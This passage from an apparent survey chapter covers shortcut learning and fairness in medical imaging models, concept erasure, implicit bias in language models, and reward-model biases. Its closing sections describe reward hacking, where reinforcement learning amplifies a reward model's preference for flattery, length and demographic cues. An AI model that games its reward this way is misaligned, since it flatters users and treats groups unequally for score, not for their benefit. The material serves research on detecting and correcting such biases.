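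1. Train the network as usual, freeze it, and fit a predictor that reads age from its last layer. The predictions were wrong by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the mean age every time gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age gets it down to 6.4, so the effusion network encoded age weakly.
2. Train new networks with two outputs, one for effusion and one for age. The layers that both outputs share learn from the gradient of L_effusion + λ · L_age, where each L is a loss. A positive λ pushes these layers to encode age, and a negative λ pushes them to discard it. Brown and colleagues used 25 values of λ and five random starts, which gave 125 networks.
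3. Measure each network's age encoding, its AUC and its unfairness.
4. Drop the networks with an AUC below 0.8 and compute the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness in the rest. A significant correlation is the sign of a shortcut.

Their measure of unfairness treats age as continuous. They fit one curve for how the chance of a positive result varies with age among patients with effusion, and another among patients without it. Each curve is a logistic regression with a slope per year of age, and the score s is the average size of the two slopes. Over Δa years, the odds of a positive result change by a factor of about

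e^(s · Δa)

A score of 0.01 means the odds change by about 10.5% per decade, and a score of zero means error rates don't rise or fall with age.

To check that the test works, Brown and colleagues made two altered versions of the training data by leaving out selected patients. In one, patients with effusion were much older than the rest, and in the other the ages matched. They then applied the test to race in the Stanford X-rays and to age in a skin-disease classifier. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with more unfairness:

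| Diagnosis and attribute | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation of encoding with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | About zero | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart and race | Does not apply | 0.47 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

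The three effusion experiments closely resemble the one in which Zech and colleagues varied pneumonia rates between hospitals. In all four, the researchers changed how strongly a cue was correlated with the disease, and the models relied on the cue more when the correlation was stronger. The cue was the hospital in the pneumonia experiment and a protected attribute in the effusion experiments. This is good evidence that the two kinds of shortcut can have the same cause.

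The experiments also show that encoding alone is a poor test. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, those trained on balanced data had odds that varied by 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on biased data. This is compatible with the findings of Yang and colleagues, who compared networks trained for the same task on the same data. Encoding can indicate which networks are less fair within one dataset, but it is of little use for comparing networks trained on different datasets.

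Among networks that detect enlarged hearts, some that encoded race less than the original were fairer across racial groups and just as accurate. A developer could use one of those.

### When age is a fair clue

The original effusion data are harder to interpret. Networks that encoded age less were slightly fairer but also less accurate, so age may have been somewhat useful for prediction.

Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, an older patient with the shadow has a 50% chance of having the disease, and a younger one has about a 7.5% chance. If a hospital orders a further scan whenever the chance exceeds 25%, it will scan the older patient but not the younger one. Among sick patients with the shadow, using age correctly therefore leads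 the hospital to find every older one and miss every younger one.

The hospital could still decide that the gap is unacceptable and scan younger patients with the shadow too, which would mean about 12 unnecessary scans for each case found. Improving how the model accounts for age can't settle that decision, because it depends on how the hospital weighs costs and harms.

Removing all trace of age would be a bad fix here, because the model would then have to give positive results to equal shares of both groups. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, cite a proof that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 18 percentage points in this example. A model that called everyone healthy would do only slightly worse, with error rates of 20% in one group and 2% in the other, for a total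 of 22 points.

Using age can also cause errors when age does affect the disease. A model may give age so much weight that it overlooks direct evidence, just as a model that relies too heavily on sex might miss breast cancer in a man. The link between age and disease may also be weaker at the hospital that uses the model than in its training data. Brown and colleagues therefore count an attribute's effect as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what "considerably" means. Yang and colleagues likewise let whoever deploys a model decide whether race may stand in for causes such as poverty. Jones and Glocker would have an expert judge each causal pathway separately.

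### Unfairness without a shortcut

Brown and colleagues conclude that an age shortcut is probably not the main cause of the acne classifier's unfairness, because unfairness didn't change systematically when they varied the network's encoding of age. The classifier did have the usual warning signs of such a shortcut. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other conditions, the network encoded age strongly, and the odds of a positive result fell by as much as 53% per decade of age.

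The statistics don't support a firmer conclusion. The correlation was 0.18 for acne, compared with the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and with about a hundred networks in each test, the two figures can't be statistically distinguished. A weak shortcut could exist in both. The stronger evidence is that the correlation was no larger in the acne data, even though the age difference was six times as large and there was far more unfairness.

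Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, including conditions that look different across groups (as hair loss does in women and men), less accurate labels for one group, and less complete records. Removing age from the acne model would probably leave most of the problem in place.

A developer can therefore test whether a model is unfair because it uses a demographic shortcut, but doing so requires training many extra networks. The tests supported this explanation for race and enlarged hearts, and for age in data deliberately skewed by age, but not for acne. A positive result doesn't rule out the other causes, since a model can both rely on a patient's race and have learned from worse labels for the same patients.

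## Removing an attribute or making the model notice it

To remove age or race from X-ray models, Kim and colleagues and Askari and Golnari edited the models' internal representations rather than the images. This method, called *concept erasure*, aims to change the representations so that nobody can read the attribute from them. The calculation is the same whether the attribute is gender or a watery background. With language models, however, some researchers have reduced a racial bias by doing the opposite, making race more prominent inside the model.

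### Subtracting a direction

The simplest form of erasure comes from work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed treating the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" as a gender direction. If g is this direction scaled to length 1, the product w · g measures how far a word's vector w leans towards "he". Erasure subtracts that amount:

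w′ = w − (w · g) g

Suppose each vector has three numbers and g = (1, 0, 0), so only the first number distinguishes "he" from "she":

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (−0.5, 0.8, 0.3) | (0, 0.8, 0.3) |
| Receptionist | (−0.4, 0.7, 0.5) | (0, 0.7, 0.5) |
| Captain | (0.5, −0.6, 0.6) | (0, −0.6, 0.6) |

Erasing gender from word representations removes the association of "nurse" with "she" and "captain" with "he". To erase the background from a bird classifier, a developer could use the difference between its average representation of photographs with water and its average for photographs with land.

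Removing one direction doesn't guarantee that a classifier can't find gender along another. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that does give a guarantee, at least for the data the developer fits it on. It makes the average representation identical in both groups:

E[x′ | A = 1] = E[x′ | A = 0]

After LEACE edits a model's representations, no linear classifier can use them to predict the attribute better than by giving everyone the same probability. Among linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the representations least. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept by steering, a common way of editing a model while it runs, is a special case of LEACE. The two are the same when the numbers in the representation average zero, have equal variance and don't correlate with each other.

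If the developer knows which group every example belongs to, the edit just shifts each group so that their averages match. For example, if one number in the representation averages 5 among men and 3 among women, and the groups are equally large, the edit subtracts 1 from every man's number and adds 1 to every woman's, so both groups average 4.

### Gender survives the subtraction

In the small example, "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" (cosine 0.97 before and after the edit) and far from "captain" (−0.56 before, −0.41 after). A program that is never given "he" or "she" could still sort the three words by stereotype.

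Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens with real embeddings. They examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and a second one, which trains new embeddings with most of the gender information in a single number and then drops that number. They took the words that had leaned most strongly towards one gender before the edit, excluding explicitly gendered words such as "mother", and checked whether a program could still predict which way each had leaned, where guessing would be right half the time.

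| Test | Subtraction: before and after | New embeddings: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters | 99.9% and 92.5% | 100% and 85.6% |
| Predicting the gender of 4,000 words after training on 1,000 others | 98.3% and 88.9% | 98.7% and 96.5% |

They also repeated three of Caliskan and colleagues' association tests. Male and female names still differed significantly in their associations with career and family, with mathematics and art, and with science and art.

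The worry is that a résumé classifier could learn from past decisions to favour words typical of men's résumés, even if its word representations no longer contain the gender direction. This seems fairly likely, but Gonen and Goldberg did not train such a classifier, and Kim and colleagues' X-ray models show that a model can encode sex very well while hardly depending on it. The same worry applies to other attributes. Subtracting any one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged, so erasing "water" from a bird classifier might leave traces of boats and piers.

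LEACE would prevent a linear classifier from recovering the attribute on the data LEACE was fitted to. It offers no protection against classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, such as the one Gonen and Goldberg used.

### Switching off features one at a time

If gender is spread over many features, a developer could look for them individually. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each internal vector x of a language model as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

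x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a *feature*, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. On any given input, fᵢ(x) is zero for most features. The constant b and the error ε(x) account for the rest of the sum. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as feminine words in a biography.

Their method is called SHIFT, and they tested it on a harder problem than Waterbirds. The training data contained biographies of male professors and female nurses, with no female professors or male nurses at all. Group DRO and Just Train Twice would have had no exceptions to give more weight to. SHIFT has four steps:

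1. Train a classifier on the internal representations of a language model, here the very small Pythia-70M.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features that matter. There were 67.
3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the person's profession. Marks and colleagues rejected 55 of the 67.
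4. Set the rejected features to zero, and optionally retrain the classifier on the same biographies.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often its answers matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
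| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, although its training data included no male nurses. The person in the third step supplied the missing information, that gender isn't part of the job. Marks and colleagues also tried using the balanced data to find the 55 features that most affected gender predictions, and switched those off instead. Overall accuracy was the same, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%, so choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them by measurement.

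Professors and nurses are an easy case for the judge because the two jobs have little in common. A feature that responds to "caring" would be harder to classify, because the word describes nursing and also fits a stereotype of women. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's representations unexplained, and nobody can inspect that part. Inspecting features also takes time, though *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biography task with a variant that needs fewer features and much less computation.

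A similar edit works on innocuous cues. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) applied one to the backgrounds in Waterbirds and to coloured bandages in photographs of skin tumours. Half of the benign tumours in their training data had a bandage nearby, against 0.5% of the malignant ones, so a network could miss a cancer because of a bandage. They labelled a small set of images for the cue and switched off the 1% of features that correlated with it most, instead of having a person read the features.

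With 25 labelled images per group, switching off features raised the worst-group accuracy of the image network ResNet50 from 33.5% to 74.9% on the tumours and from 67.9% to 83.3% on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining with the same labels reached 20.6% and 78.4%. The ranking reversed on Waterbirds for AlexNet, an older network, with 41.2% for switching off features and 58.4% for last-layer retraining. Whether the edit works therefore depends on whether the network stores the cue separately from the core feature, which can vary between networks even when the cue is the same.

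### Erasing something the label depends on

Erasing an attribute has some drawbacks that better tools can't remove. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chest tubes in 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

Suppose a model's score ignores the tube and averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else. The average score is then 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among the rest. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal. If a collapsed lung still raises the score by 1 in both groups, patients with a tube must score 0.77 lower than patients with the same diagnosis and no tube, so erasure has turned the tube into evidence against the disease. Makar and D'Amour saw the same reversal in a network they trained towards demographic parity,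 which began to use sex in the opposite direction.

He and colleagues also calculate how much this reduces ranking accuracy, assuming bell-shaped scores with the same spread in every group. Take a model that ranks a sick patient above a healthy one 90% of the time when both have tubes or neither does. After erasure, that figure would be about 62% when the sick patient has a tube and the healthy one doesn't, which is the case in about 39% of all comparisons between a sick patient and a healthy one.

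Their alternative equalizes the averages separately for sick and healthy patients. It is a linear counterpart of equalized odds, as LEACE is of demographic parity, and on the X-rays it recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost. They also predicted how much performance LEACE would lose for 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, and the predictions tracked the observed losses. Their formula doesn't depend on what the attributes mean, so erasing gender should reduce performance as much as erasing hat-wearing would if it had the same statistics.

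### When fair representations can help

*Fair representation learning* builds erasure into training, as the DANN method did in Yang and colleagues' study of X-rays. It trains the network to learn a representation that carries no information about a person's group but keeps as much other information as possible. Jones and colleagues prove that it can't do both when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

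They call a fair representation *effective* if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. They assume that ordinary training keeps only what helps predict the label, so a fair representation can be effective only if group features help predict the label in the training data. They call it *harmless* if it loses nothing useful for predicting the test labels, which requires that group features don't help in the test data. If the training and test data have the same distribution, group features help in both or in neither, so a fair representation can't be both effective and harmless.

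Real networks don't fully satisfy the assumption, since Kim and colleagues' models encoded sex even though it wasn't needed. But erasing information that a model doesn't use shouldn't improve its predictions much.

Despite the proof, erasure can still help, because the test labels may be wrong. The more biased employer accepted only 200 of the 500 qualified Blues, and a model trained on its decisions rejects every Blue unless the group is erased. Among the 2,000 applicants, erasure lowers agreement with the employer's decisions from 90% to 85% but raises accuracy about who is qualified from 75% to 100%. A developer who can test only against the employer's decisions will see the drop in agreement but can't measure the gain in accuracy.

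Erasure was less reliable in practice. Jones and colleagues altered medical image datasets to create each of their three kinds of disparity, trained networks with and without fair representation learning, and tested them on unaltered images. Fair representations improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the disease looked different in the two groups and the network could easily distinguish them. They gave little benefit when the groups differed in how common the disease was, which is the kind of disparity in Waterbirds, or in how accurately it was labelled.

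Where group membership was hard to detect, the fair representations made accuracy substantially worse for both groups, probably because the features that reveal the group are then entangled with those that reveal the disease. In Yang and colleagues' study, DANN narrowed the gaps between groups at new hospitals, but gaps can narrow even when accuracy falls for everyone.

### Reasoning and word associations

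Erasure is based on the assumption that a model will treat people better if it can't detect their group. Two experiments on language models cast doubt on this. Both compare social associations with associations unrelated to people.

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer puts it through *post-training*, which teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Most models will then reject a stereotype if someone asks about it directly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested the models indirectly, with a version of the psychological test that Caliskan and colleagues had adapted for word vectors. The prompt lists words such as "salary" and "wedding" in random order and asks the model to write one of two names, perhaps Ben or Julia, next to each. If p is the share of career words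 that get "Ben" and q is the share of family words that get "Julia", the bias score is

score = p + q − 1

A score of 1 means the answers follow the stereotype completely, 0 means they are balanced, and −1 means they reverse it. The researchers found significant bias on 15 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated those 15 tests on models from four companies, with and without written reasoning before the answer. They ran each test 50 times in each condition:

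| Models | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| All | 0.488 | 0.299 |

The overall fall comes almost entirely from the GPT and Claude models. The Claude result is more convincing than the GPT result because Apsel and Jones could switch reasoning on and off in one Claude model. For GPT, they compared two different models, which may also differ in their post-training. The Llama result is weak evidence about reasoning because they asked the model to think step by step but also to write only the answers, so it may not have reasoned at all.

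For the non-social test, Apsel and Jones used words that people rate as neutral but that tend to appear near positive or negative words. "Restore" often occurs near words like "peace" and "health", and "cause" near words like "damage" and "illness". More often than chance, models paired four words that tend to have positive neighbors (provide, gain, guarantee, restore) with pleasant words, and four that tend to have negative neighbors (cause, commit, peddle, ease) with unpleasant words. Reasoning did not significantly change this (t = −1.02, p = .31). If anything, the scores of the GPT and Claude models rose slightly.

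Apsel and Jones conclude that reasoning doesn't weaken learned associations in general. The evidence is weak because they tested only one non-social topic, with eight target words. Five of the 15 social topics also showed no significant change, so a randomly chosen social topic would have had a one in three chance of giving the same result.

Two of the social tests suggest that reasoning reduces an association when the words are clearly about a social group, but has little effect when they could be about something else. In the skin tone test, models pair "light" and "dark" with pleasant and unpleasant words, and the average score was 0.993 without reasoning and 0.991 with it. In the racial guilt test, they pair "White" and "Black" with words such as "innocent" and "criminal", and the average score fell from 0.990 to 0.560 with reasoning. In the GPT models, it fell from 0.998 to 0.094. Apsel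 and Jones point out that "light" and "dark" have common meanings unrelated to people.

### Black as a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a similar pattern and looked inside the model for the reason. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons. In the explicit prompts, the model states how far it agrees that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". In the implicit prompts, it pairs the words itself. An unbiased model would agree with 0% of the explicit statements and would pair "black" with the negative word in 50% of the implicit pairings.

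Post-training reduced Llama 3 70B's explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised its implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%.

This seems to be because the post-trained model treats "black" in a bare list of words as a colour. When Sun and colleagues added a phrase that made the colour meaning explicit, implicit bias hardly changed, at 93.6%. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, implicit bias fell to 38.5%, slightly below the neutral figure.

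They checked this in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the model's internal representation of "black" or "white" from a word-pairing prompt, inserted it into a question about whether a blank refers to race or colour, and measured

race blindness = (rise in the probability of "color") − (rise in the probability of "race")

In the post-trained model, the score for "black" and "white" was 0.188, almost identical to the 0.189 for prompts explicitly about colour. Names scored −0.345. Before post-training, the score for "black" and "white" was −0.022, so the representation fit both meanings about equally.

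If avoiding biased answers depends on the model detecting race, making race more prominent should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues took the representations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and put them into the word-pairing prompts. Implicit bias in the 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The change worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18, perhaps because the words' meaning is already fixed by that point.

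They also trained the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" receive an answer about race, which lowered implicit bias to 42.4%. This result is weaker evidence for their explanation because many of the answers describe racial unfairness and could have taught the model to avoid stereotypes as well as to notice race. When they trained only the early layers, explicit bias fell too, from 61.1% to 11.5%, and the share of questions the model did not clearly answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. Training all the layers raised that share to 16.8%.

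The starting figure of 61.1% is a problem for the explanation. The 70B model rejects racist statements when asked and is biased only indirectly. But Sun and colleagues measured race blindness and tested both remedies on the 8B model, which often accepted such statements even when race was obvious.

It is also debatable whether the 91.4% measures racial bias. If the model is treating "black" as a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may be innocuous, since many revolvers are black. Sun and colleagues count any association as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is reasonable when people will read the model's output, but it means that an answer with an innocuous origin can still have a harmful effect.

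### A norm for one kind of association

Both experiments fit the idea that post-training adds a norm against social stereotypes but no comparable norm for other associations. On this view, a model learns to link "Black" with "criminal" the same way it learns to link "cause" with "damage", from words that occur together. Post-training then teaches it to suppress only the first kind of link, which it does only when it recognises the link as social. Apsel and Jones suggest a similar explanation, though they couldn't inspect how the companies trained their models.

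A norm explains one result better than a general weakening of associations does. With reasoning, Claude's score for linking men with power went from 0.703 to −0.247, so it linked power with women more often than with men. Weakening an association shouldn't reverse it, but applying a norm too strongly could. Arcuschin and colleagues suspected a similar overcorrection when all the gender effects in their hiring and loan tests favoured women.

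Other results fit less well. Reasoning raised the GPT models' score for linking old people with unpleasant words from 0.467 to 0.752. It barely changed Gemini's results, although Google presumably also trains its models to avoid stereotypes. Reasoning may also help models recognise a famous psychology test and give the answers considered good. Apsel and Jones did not analyse the written reasoning, which might have shown whether this happened. A more direct test would post-train a model against a harmless association and check whether reasoning then weakened that association too.

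The idea of an added norm is plausible, but two experiments on a few models from 2024 and 2025 can't establish it. If it is right, the two kinds of correlation start out alike but respond differently when the model is made to notice the attribute. Prompting a model to notice race can activate a restraint it already has, while a bird classifier has no such restraint about water. Erasing race from a post-trained language model could backfire by removing the signal that the restraint depends on. Sun and colleagues did not test that directly, but the rise in bias when their model interpreted "black" as a colour suggests that it might.

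### Tasks where the group matters

A model that can't detect groups will also fail at tasks where the right answer depends on them. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to treat groups differently when appropriate *difference awareness*. In their example, US law can require a shop that bans headwear at work to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab, but not for a baseball cap. They found that 32 of 37 existing fairness benchmarks for language models reward treating all groups the same.

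They wrote eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions the right answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats both alike. Two scores summarise the results:

difference awareness = (correct answers that single out a group) / (questions that call for one)

contextual awareness = (correct answers that single out a group) / (those answers + answers that single out a group when none should be)

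Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions, half of which call for picking a group. It picks the right group in 600 of those 1,000 and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the rest. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness.

Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, two models from 2024, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on these. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that told a model to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on matters of fact. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say neither sex was when told to be unbiased. Prompts in the other direction raised difference awareness but also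 made models single out groups when they shouldn't have.

Four of the eight benchmarks depend on disputed value judgments, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that match their own values. The factual questions alone show that treating everyone identically can be a mistake.

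Innocuous features can pose the same problem, because erasing a feature is safe only if no correct answer depends on it. Some correct answers depend on negation words in MultiNLI, just as some depend on religion in the headwear case. No correct answer depends on the background in Waterbirds or on gender, a protected attribute, in the classifier of professors and nurses.

Low difference awareness might mean that models can't recognise relevant differences, or that they fall back on a simple rule of equal treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*. They had models first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, and then answer the question. This two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, covering ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna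 from 2026, and the four benchmarks about values. It nearly always beat answering directly, asking the model to remove bias from its first answer, or giving it definitions of the two principles.

These gains suggest that the models had more ability than their usual answers showed, and that post-training may have taught them a cruder norm than "avoid stereotypes", closer to "treat everyone the same". But difference awareness rises whenever a model singles out the right group more often, even if it hasn't become better at judging when to. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting a model's answer to the first step didn't always improve its final decision and sometimes made it worse, so a model can notice that a group matters and still draw the wrong conclusion.

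## Reward models and one penalty for length, flattery and discrimination

Post-training often uses a *reward model*, which scores each response as a stand-in for human judgement. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. If the scores depend on a response's length, whether it agrees with the user, or which race the prompt mentions, the language model can learn the same biases.

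### From preferences to scores

The training data for a reward model are comparisons. People read a prompt x and two responses and choose the better one. The usual assumption, called the *Bradley–Terry model*, is that the chance of choosing y₁ over y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of

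−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. A reward model is therefore a classifier of pairs, and it can pick up shortcuts like any other classifier. Suppose one response in every pair begins "Yes, you are right", and people choose that response 80% of the time. If nothing else separates the two responses, the loss is lowest when the phrase adds log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, to the score.

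The next stage can turn this preference into a habit. Reinforcement learning raises the language model's average score, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model π_ref. The best possible result, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β = 0.5, the 1.39 points multiply the odds of the phrase by 16. A model that used to agree half the time would agree 94% of the time, although people preferred agreement in only 80% of the pairs. A language model can produce more of whatever raises its score, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Image classifiers have no such second stage, and a bird classifier can't add water to a photograph.

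Length is the best-known example. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) used preferences from three ordinary reward models to train Gemma 2 with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Gemma 2's average response became 16% to 26% longer and contained more bold text.

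Reward models also react to demographic words. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Skywork, a widely used reward model, on the same response under two prompts that differed only in race or gender. Skywork scored the response higher under the "white" prompt than the "black" one in 69% of comparisons, and higher under "male" than "female" in 74%.

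*BiasScope* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its automated search for biases in language models that act as judges ended up with mostly cognitive biases and almost no social ones, even when it began from a list of social biases. Both findings could be right, because a judge that writes out a verdict may behave differently from a reward model that outputs a number.

### One penalty, four biases

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to remove four biases with one method. They wanted scores to be counterfactually invariant to cues such as length, meaning that changing only the cue would not change the score. Changing only the length of a response is as hard as it was with résumés, so they used a consequence of invariance that Veitch and colleagues had derived, that the scores should be statistically independent of the cue.

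The developer sorts the responses into bins according to the cue, such as short, medium and long, and trains the reward model to minimize

−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ · Σ over m, m′ of MMD(P_m(r), P_m′(r))

The first term is the usual loss. In the second, P_m(r) is the distribution of scores in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, measures how far apart two distributions are:

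MMD(P, Q) = max over f of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f])²

where f ranges over a fixed family of functions. The penalty is zero when every bin has the same distribution of scores. The bins can just as well hold responses with and without a flattering phrase, or responses that mention different demographic groups.

The method has two versions. The *unconditional* version compares all the responses in one bin with all those in another, like demographic parity. The *conditional* version compares chosen responses with chosen ones and rejected with rejected, like equalized odds.

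In their flattery data, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. Even a reward model that ignored the phrase would therefore give higher scores, on average, to responses that contain it. Only the unconditional version would penalize that model, much as LEACE distorted scores that ignored the chest tube.

Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 3 8B for each bias. For three of the four, they reported these results after reinforcement learning:

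| Bias | Measure | Ordinary reward model | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Prompts where all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase | 92.7% | 19.8% | 62.6% |
| Concept | Lean towards "positive" when a Yelp review mentions price | 18.9 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| Discrimination | Average effect of gender, race and age on decisions | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

For the fourth bias, length, both versions won more comparisons against the original model than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty did.

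The same formula therefore reduced three innocuous biases and one social bias, which supports the claim that the same fixes work on both kinds. But the conditional version worked best on flattery and price, while the unconditional version worked best on discrimination. A developer who chose a version by its results on the innocuous cues would have chosen the less effective one for the social bias.

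The choice has other drawbacks. In the discrimination test, the model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant, and the person's group is either stated or implied by a name. When the group was only implied, the conditional version raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. The unconditional version lowered it to 0.070 but barely changed the effect of race (0.230 to 0.213). About two thirds of the unconditional version's improvement on implied groups came from age. Without margins of error, it is hard to know how much of this is due to chance.

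It isn't clear why the unconditional version did better on discrimination. The chosen and rejected responses share a prompt, so a group named in the prompt doesn't predict which response people chose. The unconditional version therefore shouldn't penalize a fair model. The conditional version also splits the data in two before comparing 60 demographic bins, which leaves fewer examples for each comparison.

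The flattery result is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the user in these prompts suggests the *correct* answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment shows that the penalty can discourage a stock phrase, but not that it stops a model from agreeing with mistakes. Second, a small drop in how often a model uses the phrase can greatly reduce the chance that all 50 responses contain it. If the rate were the same for every prompt, a fall from 99.8% to 97% would produce the reported drop. The rate probably varies between prompts, so the real fall may be larger.

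The concept experiments used reviews from Yelp, the film site IMDB and Amazon, filtered so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept. On IMDB, the conditional version reduced the bias most but lowered average accuracy on reviews that mention the concept from 73.9% to 57.6%. Part of that reduction may come from the classifier getting worse, because a model that guesses at random has no bias towards either answer. The unconditional version raised accuracy to 88.0% but removed less of the bias.

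### Cues that nobody names

The penalty works only on a cue that the developer has named. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this limitation by splitting the reward model's internal representation into two parts and basing the score only on the first. They use a second network to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training makes those predictions fail so that what people care about ends up in the first part. The method reduced sensitivity to length and flattery, but Yang and colleagues did not test it on demographic bias.

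*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that genuine preferences can be separated from spurious ones without naming the cue, if several people's preferences are available and some further conditions hold. One condition is that no spurious factor influences everyone. If all the annotators favour long answers, their preferences alone can't show whether length is a bias or something people really want.

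The same limit applies to prejudice that every annotator shares. Social bias isn't necessarily harder to find than length bias, though, because people from different groups may disagree about a stereotype but all favour longer answers. A developer could therefore learn more from a varied panel than from a larger panel of similar people.

### Helpfulness and sensitivity to race and gender

Demir and colleagues studied what reinforcement learning does to a model that starts with little demographic bias. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention people. They then trained it on pairs of prompts that called for the same answer and differed only in race or gender, using Skywork's scores as the reward.

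The model became more helpful, as measured by Skywork's scores on separate prompts with no demographic content, but also more sensitive to race and gender. Its yes-or-no decisions varied more between groups, and it answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer was to treat groups equally. Language models used as judges rated its open-ended responses lower on consistent advice, consistent tone, equal assumptions about people's abilities, and avoiding needless remarks about race or gender.

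The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples 16 responses to each prompt and compares their scores only with one another. If Skywork adds a quarter of a point to every response under a "white" prompt, the addition therefore cancels out.

But part of the difference doesn't cancel. Responses written for the "white" prompt scored 0.331 points higher under that prompt than under the "black" one, while responses written for the "black" prompt scored only 0.153 points higher under the "white" one. Half the difference between these figures, about 0.09 points, is a bonus for matching the response to the race in the prompt. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15 points. Reinforcement learning can train a model to earn these bonuses by writing different answers for different groups.

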